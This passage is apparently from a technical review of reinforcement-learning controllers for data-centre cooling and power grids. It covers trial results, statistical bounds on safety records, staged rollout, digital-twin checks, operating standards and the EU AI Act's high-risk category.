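
loss = ‖ f(z, a) + g(z′, a) ‖²

Here z and z′ are the model's internal descriptions of the room before and after the step, a describes the action, and f and g are the forward and backward predictions. Heat does not flow backwards, so the condition is best understood as a consistency check. A model that has only memorised its data is less likely to pass this check in unfamiliar states.

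The third measure kept the policy close to what the old controllers did. The policy is trained to maximise the predicted return minus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one, and minus the mismatch above. It can therefore improve on past practice, but large departures from it incur a large penalty.

### Safety as part of the reward

Zhan and colleagues have no separate safety cost and describe no filter. The reward includes a penalty for each temperature sensor in the cold aisles:

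penalty = ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C and 25°C is the operator's limit. The penalty is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. It starts to rise before the limit, which encourages the policy to leave a margin. Similar terms penalise warm air leaving the cooling units, high fan speeds and open valves.

Because the reward adds up the penalties for all sensors, improvements in one place can outweigh a breach in another. Suppose an action cools ten sensors from 23°C to 22°C but warms an eleventh from 24°C to 25.5°C. The ten small improvements lower the total penalty by 0.78, and the breach raises it by 0.66. If fans and valves use the same energy either way, the reward would favour the action that breaks the limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some conditions, and propose a method with explicit constraints as future work.

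To avoid abrupt changes, the system averages the policy's latest output with the previous four before sending a command. If the policy raises a fan from 50% to 100%, the fan runs at 60% at first and reaches full speed only after 20 minutes. This delay is acceptable for gradual changes but far too long after a sudden loss of cooling.

### What the savings and the clean record cover

The data-centre operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The table shows the energy used by the air-cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

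| Controller in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5–6 May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Policy on 4 units, 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Policy on 6 units, 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units, autumn | 3.40% (24 hours) | 4.85% (55 hours) |

Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14% to 21% for the air-cooling units alone, not counting the chillers and cooling towers. For every 100 kWh the servers used, the policy saved about 1 kWh. The tests in early May are the most convincing, because they took place within days of the PID runs. The larger savings in autumn are relative to PID runs from about six months earlier.

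The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked the water temperature and pump speed before and after two changeovers and found little difference. A large shift is therefore unlikely, but measuring the chillers' energy use would settle the question.

Over more than 2,000 hours, the cold aisles never exceeded the 25°C limit. Among these trials, this is the longest live run explicitly reported to have no violations. The PID controllers also stayed below the limit throughout a 14-day comparison, so the lack of violations does not show whether the policy is safer than the controllers it replaced. The limit is 2°C below the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, which leaves some margin before servers are at risk.

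In many of those hours, the policy controlled only part of the room. During its 14-day run, for example, it controlled four units and the PID loops controlled the other six. If the policy had cooled its part too little, the other units might have made up for it. The policy controlled every unit in two of the tabulated runs, which lasted 79 hours in total.

### Comparing learners with 22 servers

The operator did not allow riskier methods in the data centre, so Zhan and colleagues built a test bed with 22 servers and one air-cooling unit. A controller adjusted the unit's temperature setpoint every two minutes. The cold aisle had a stricter limit of 22°C. They ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads, from 4.9 to 8.0 kW.

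Two of the competing methods saved energy but let the cold aisle overheat. One was CCA, an RL method designed for training in a simulator but trained here on recorded data. The other was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method. CQL is called "conservative" because it assigns low values to actions that are rare in its data, which does not necessarily keep temperatures low. These failures show that training on recorded data does not by itself make a policy safe.

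Zhan and colleagues' method stayed below the limit at all three loads, and they report that it was the most efficient. The comparison also included PID, MPC and FISOR, an offline RL method that treats safety as a hard constraint. Eighteen hours of testing per method is enough to reveal a controller that regularly overheats the aisle, as CCA and CQL did, but not one that does so once a month.

The group also made the temperature penalty five and ten times larger. The aisle temperature stayed below the limit in every case, and energy use changed little. They take this as a sign that the penalty weight needs little tuning. It could also mean that the policy rarely came close enough to the limit for the penalty to matter.

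### What 2,000 hours can rule out

If breaches occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 2,000 hours, the upper bound is 0.0015 breaches an hour, or about one every 670 hours. A room in continuous use could have up to 13 breaches a year without contradicting Zhan and colleagues' record. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that. For the 79 hours in which the policy controlled every unit, the bound is only about one breach every 26 hours.

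An operator who wanted the same confidence that breaches happen less than once in ten years would need about 30 years of operation without a breach. Thirty similar rooms could accumulate that in one year if their failures were independent. Google may have enough operating hours across its sites to estimate this, but it has not published the necessary figures.

Treating the hours as independent is optimistic, because consecutive hours share the same weather, equipment and policy. A heatwave or a faulty software update could cause many breaches close together, possibly in several rooms at once. If breaches cluster like this, 2,000 hours without a breach are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

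Dangerous conditions may also never have arisen during a trial. If a cooling unit fails once a year on average, there is an 80% chance that it will not fail during a 2,000-hour trial. If the unit does not fail, a trial without safety violations provides no information about how the policy responds to such a failure.

The safety evidence from the other trials has different gaps. BCOOLER broke some limits on readings often enough for its rate of common, minor breaches to be compared with the old controller's. But the old rules took over again after a day, so slow problems had little time to develop. Lazic and colleagues' trial was too short to give a useful estimate of how often rare events happen. The best argument for its safety is that no fan or valve could leave its approved range.

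None of these three trials cooled chips directly with liquid, a setup in which temperatures can rise within a minute after a jump in load. Their records therefore provide little evidence about such systems, even if the learning method is the same.

A team can learn about rare failures faster by causing faults deliberately than by waiting for them. The 22-server test bed would suit this because a stuck sensor or stopped fan there would endanger few machines. If the controller and its safeguards handled 20 independent trials of one fault without overheating, the team could say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure under those conditions is at most 14%. This bound is loose, but it applies to the conditions in which a safeguard is needed, and the team could obtain it in days.

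## Reviews, standards and law on putting a learned controller into service

### What the reviews count

Ullah and colleagues reviewed 28 data-centre studies, five of which had no controller in the loop. Of the 23 that tested a controller, 18 (about 78%) did so only in simulation, two used a test bed or field deployment, and three used a production facility.

These numbers are rough because one person coded the papers from their abstracts and each of the 20 searches returned at most ten records. Resampling gives a 95% interval of 46% to 82% for the share of the 28 studies that used only simulation. The 28 also include work on job scheduling, and not all of them use RL. The operators' own studies that Ullah and colleagues cite as production evidence describe a model that predicts power usage effectiveness, a similar tool for tuning cooling setpoints, and a system that delays flexible computing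 work until electricity is cleaner. The count therefore does not represent three successful trials of safe RL.

Kahil, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, reviewed 65 RL studies of cooling and computing. They too name the lack of real-time validation as a main gap, along with the lack of standard measures of energy savings.

Ullah and colleagues found that studies often don't specify the baseline controller and rarely state which equipment the savings cover. If fans use a tenth of a site's cooling energy, a policy that saves 20% of fan energy saves 2% of cooling energy, and a study could report either figure. One earlier review recorded savings from 2% to 89% for machine learning. In the deep-RL cooling studies that Ullah and colleagues coded, savings range from about 7% to 27%.

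Only the safe-RL studies reported violations. For the others, readers cannot tell whether a controller saved energy by running the plant better or by running it closer to or beyond its limits. Shared benchmarks for data centres appeared only in 2024 and 2025, and Ullah and colleagues found no published attempt to reproduce the earlier headline results on them.

There is even less evidence for power systems. Su and colleagues found few real-world experiments and attribute this mainly to safety, because some safe-RL methods cannot yet enforce limits early in training.

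### Where benchmarks and plants differ

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) listed nine obstacles to using RL outside the laboratory, including learning from fixed logs, learning from few samples, and limits that the controller should never or rarely break. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) turned the list into formal definitions and benchmark tests in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Schlegel, White and colleagues applied the list to electricity grids in a 2025 workshop paper, *Towards understanding the challenges of applying reinforcement learning to the power grid*. Lademann and colleagues cite the workshop paper for the point that thermal systems react more slowly than grids, so a delay that hardly matters in a heating network can matter a great deal on a feeder.

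*RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid operation, adds that grid operators choose from a combinatorially large set of actions. The table compares five of the obstacles with what benchmarks usually assume and gives examples from plants and grids.

| Challenge | Usual benchmark assumption | Cooling, heating and charging | Power grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The policy reads the simulator's state without error | Nobody measures wear in a pump or deposits in a pipe; sensors drift | Many feeders have meters at only some locations |
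| Delays | Readings arrive at once and actions take effect in the next step | Port data can arrive a quarter of an hour late | A one-second lag matters when the policy acts every second |
| Changing equipment | The equations stay the same from training to testing | Machines lose efficiency; owners add equipment or change tariffs | Utilities switch feeders to new layouts |
| Unstated limits | The designer writes down every limit before training | Operators often assume limits without specifying them, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note | Specialists disagree about which voltage limits are hard |
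| Operator acceptance | Only reward and safety cost count | Staff distrust operating patterns unlike the old rules | Staff cannot compare so many possible actions by hand |

Some benchmarks relax one or two of these assumptions, but a plant violates several at once. If a pump wears and its flow sensor drifts, the policy can observe these changes only indirectly, because its actions no longer have their usual effect.

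Changing equipment can take the most work of the five over a controller's lifetime. Lademann and colleagues point out that a new machine or tariff may require engineers to adapt the simulator, retrain the policy and repeat the search for good training settings. Manufacturers often do not disclose the logic of their local controllers, so even the first simulator may include guesses about it.

Limits can go unstated because a complete and consistent list is hard to write, as the Trane trials showed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest learning policies for a range of constraint levels, so that the operator can see how much reward is lost at each level before choosing one. This suits soft limits, where an operator would accept small violations for a large gain, but not hard limits, where the operator has no choice of level.

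They also recommend counting violations of each limit separately. Suppose one cooling policy breaks the humidity limit ten times a month, and another breaks the humidity limit twice and the server temperature limit five times. The second has fewer violations in total, seven against ten, but few operators would prefer it.

### Explaining a policy to the people who run the plant

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite Uptime Institute survey results showing that the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the decline to growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to follow.

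One remedy is to approximate the policy with a model that people can read. Naug and colleagues converted their learned cooling-tower controller into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the readings. The tree achieved about 93% of the original controller's reward, and its first questions were about outdoor wet-bulb temperature and tower water temperature, as an engineer would expect. But the tree has 1,695 nodes, so an operator can check the top few levels but could hardly check all of it.

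For the server cabinets, the tree's coolant temperature differed from the original policy's by an average of 4.36°C, which is too much for the tree to serve as an explanation of that policy. An operator who wants a readable controller would do better to install and test the tree itself, accepting any loss of performance.

Naug and colleagues also used language models to explain the controller's individual actions. In one example, a human expert agreed with the reason given for a higher coolant temperature but found no explanation of how the controller had divided the coolant among three branches. A plausible explanation of one part of an action can lead staff to trust the other parts too much.

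### A staged rollout

Naug and colleagues propose four phases for moving from their benchmark, *LC-Opt*, to a working plant. The benchmark currently supports only the first phase, and the other three are plans.

Operators first train the policy in the simulator and develop guardrails, rules that stop it from breaking thermal or power limits. Guardrails tuned in a simulator inherit its errors. Performance also varies with the learning algorithm and the plant size, which a test of one algorithm on one plant size would not show. The best controller, trained with PPO, kept temperatures in range 95.6% of the time, while the same design trained with soft actor-critic reached only 84.3%. On a simulated plant with 15 cabinets instead of the five used in training, the PPO version's share fell to 86.2%, and its cooling towers used slightly more power than under the conventional controller.

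The trained policy then runs a physical test bed, a smaller liquid-cooling system. This exposes sensor noise, valve behaviour and communication faults, but the delays can be quite different from those in the full plant. Water travelling at 2 metres a second takes 10 seconds to pass through 20 metres of pipe and two and a half minutes to pass through 300 metres. A policy that is stable on the test bed can therefore overcorrect on the full plant.

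In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings from a working data centre and computes its actions, but the software only logs them while the existing controller stays in charge. This is a good test of data connections and computing time. It also shows how often the policy's actions would break a known limit or include a setpoint that staff find absurd.

Shadow mode records the policy's proposed actions without carrying them out, so it cannot show where those actions would lead. Suppose the existing controller holds a hall at 23°C and the policy keeps proposing slightly warmer air. Each proposal looks harmless at 23°C. If the policy had been in control, it might have warmed the hall to 26°C within an hour, and the log does not show what it would have proposed at that temperature.

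Statistical methods can sometimes estimate a policy's performance from another controller's logs, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that this becomes harder as the two differ more. If the two agree on 90% of decisions, independently at each step, they agree for a whole hour of 12 steps 28% of the time. The chance that they agree for a whole day of 288 steps is less than one in a trillion, so the logs will almost certainly not contain a full day run as the policy would have run it.

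**Supervised control of a non-critical part.** Finally, the policy controls a small part of the plant under human supervision. Its mistakes now have real but limited consequences. As in the Chinese server rooms, however, the units still under conventional control may compensate for a weak policy, and the non-critical part may never carry the loads that make the rest difficult to cool. Supervisors may also become slow to step in after weeks of uneventful operation.

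The plan gives no numerical thresholds for moving from one phase to the next. An operator could set these in advance, such as a maximum number of guardrail interventions per week and a successful handover to the old controller under full load. Without them, a team under pressure to show savings can decide that the last phase went well enough to move on.

### Checking each action in a digital twin

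DCVerse, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, adds a check that continues after the rollout. It relies on a digital twin, a simulator that live measurements keep up to date. At each decision, the software

1. updates the twin with the latest readings;
2. collects candidate actions from a library of trained policies;
3. simulates each candidate and projects unsafe ones into the safe range;
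4. selects the best candidate, which an expert may approve, change or replace with a conservative action.

Zhang and colleagues built the twin from a real data centre and calibrated it on past records. Its average error was 1.9% for total cooling power and 1.0% for the temperature of the air returning from the servers. They then trained policies in the twin and tested them there against a rule-based controller. The best policy used 4.09% less power and kept every reading within the contract's limits on inlet temperature and humidity.

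The saving and the absence of violations both come from the digital twin, so they show what the policy can do if the twin is accurate. The published calibration errors do not cover inlet temperature or humidity, the two quantities that the contract limits. Accurate predictions of average return-air conditions are poor evidence that the twin also predicts conditions at the hottest rack's inlet accurately.

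Choosing among many candidate actions can also select one that appears safe only because the twin's prediction is wrong. Suppose ten actions would each bring a server inlet to 27.3°C, above a limit of 27.0°C, and the twin's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3°C. Each action then has a 16% chance of appearing safe, but the chance that at least one does is 82%. Similar actions have similar errors, so the real chance would be lower than 82%, but still higher than for a single action. Requiring predicted temperatures to stay some margin below the limit would help. So would simulating the action again after projection, which the published procedure does not do.

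An expert would find it hard to keep reviewing every action, because a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Google's operators had already found its cooling recommendations laborious to follow. It would be more practical to send the expert only the actions that differ greatly from past practice or leave little safety margin.

### The standards that define the limits

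Benchmarks usually check whether voltage stays within 5% of nominal at each simulated step. This matches Range A of the American standard ANSI C84.1 for voltage at the customer's connection. The standard's wider Range B allows about 8% below nominal and 6% above, provided such excursions are limited in extent, frequency and duration.

The European standard EN 50160 instead uses ten-minute averages for low-voltage customers. Each week, 95% of these averages must lie within 10% of nominal, and the rest may fall as low as 15% below nominal but may not exceed 10% above it. A week has 1,008 ten-minute periods, so about 50 of them, or eight hours in total, may fall between 0.85 and 0.90 p.u.

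A benchmark's violation rate does not directly show whether a controller meets either standard. A node at 1.06 p.u. counts as a violation in most benchmarks but complies with EN 50160. Three minutes at 1.15 p.u. and seven at 1.05 p.u. also comply because the ten-minute average is 1.08 p.u., but the peak could damage equipment or make inverters disconnect. Tests of a controller intended for Europe should therefore report both ten-minute averages at customers' connections and the worst instantaneous values.

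The ASHRAE temperature ranges for server rooms are guidelines with no legal force, but a contract can make them binding. In DCVerse's case study, the service agreement requires inlet air between 18°C and 27°C and relative humidity between 30% and 60%. The agreement turns ASHRAE's recommended temperature range, which many operators treat as a soft limit, into a hard commitment to the customer.

ASHRAE also limits how fast temperatures may change. For equipment without tape storage, the limits are 20°C in an hour and 5°C in any 15 minutes. A policy that warms the inlet air from 20°C to 26°C in ten minutes stays within the recommended range but breaks the 15-minute limit, and a safety cost that records only temperatures above 27°C would not record the violation.

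### Protection that does not depend on the controller

Functional safety is the engineering practice of making sure protective equipment works when something else fails. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process industries such as chemicals. Both standards call for enough separation between protection and ordinary control that one fault is unlikely to disable them both.

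A common way to estimate the remaining risk is

accident rate = demand rate × probability that the protection fails when needed

Suppose the old controller lets a server hall reach its emergency temperature once in ten years, and the emergency cooling fails one time in a hundred. The hall then overheats once in 1,000 years on average. If a learned policy reaches the emergency temperature twice a year, the hall overheats once in 50 years with the same protection. Restoring the old level of safety would require protection that fails once in 2,000 demands. Independent protection therefore limits the harm a bad policy can do, but the risk still depends on how often the policy needs that protection.

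Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the safety standard. A learned controller would have to run for about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to support even that rate with 95% confidence. The 2,000 hours without such a failure in the Chinese server rooms support only a rate 150 times higher.

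Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a watchdog controller may take over when a policy breaks a limit, but say that designers should not explicitly rely on it. Functional safety depends on this kind of protection, but a team can follow both approaches by testing the policy and the protection separately. The policy should stay within its limits in simulation with the watchdog disabled, and the protection should work even if the policy sends the worst command it can.

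Whether a fallback is independent depends on its sensors, software and equipment. The fallback in the Darmstadt heating network relies on the temperature sensor in the middle of the passive tank. If that sensor sticks at 60°C, neither the policy nor the fallback can respond to a cold tank. A separate thermostat wired directly to the boiler would still work.

Charging sites have circuit breakers, which tripped in Brussels when a software filter miscalculated the load. Inverters have trip settings. By default, the American standard IEEE 1547-2018 requires them to stop supplying the grid within 0.16 seconds when voltage exceeds 1.20 p.u. Servers shut themselves down when they overheat. These safeguards protect equipment and people, but when they act, cars stop charging, solar power is lost and servers go offline. An operator still needs the policy, filter and fallback to keep such interruptions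 rare.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. One entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that controls a grid or data centre therefore falls under this entry only if it is intended as a safety component.

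Under Article 3 of the Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

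A policy that chooses chilled-water setpoints to save energy has no safety function. If it fails and independent protection returns the plant to the old rules, the operator loses only some energy savings. On this reading, the policy falls outside the category, and the examples in the recital support that.

The opposing argument relies on the second half of the definition. A malfunctioning policy could overheat servers, which are property. The definition does not specify whether to judge the failure before or after other protection has acted, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. This argument is much stronger if the fallback shares the policy's sensors, or if the policy can push the plant into an unsafe state faster than the protection responds.

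An energy optimiser with tested, independent protection is probably not a safety component, while a learned system that provides the protection probably is. A partly learned voltage filter such as HetGPS would be hard to exclude if a utility relied on it. Charging sites are a less certain case, because they sell electricity to drivers but the loss of one garage rarely threatens the wider supply.

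The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare a human decision. Google's first cooling system, which advised human operators, would fit this exemption more easily than one that acts alone. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. An operator that builds a controller and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider.

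High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For this category, providers can generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the first one. The provider of a controller that retrains every day, as the one at the Trane plants did, would therefore need to document the limits of that retraining beforehand.

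The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators can find the binding date in the current consolidated text, since the original regulation does not show later amendments. The duties generally apply to systems in service before that date only if their design later changes significantly.
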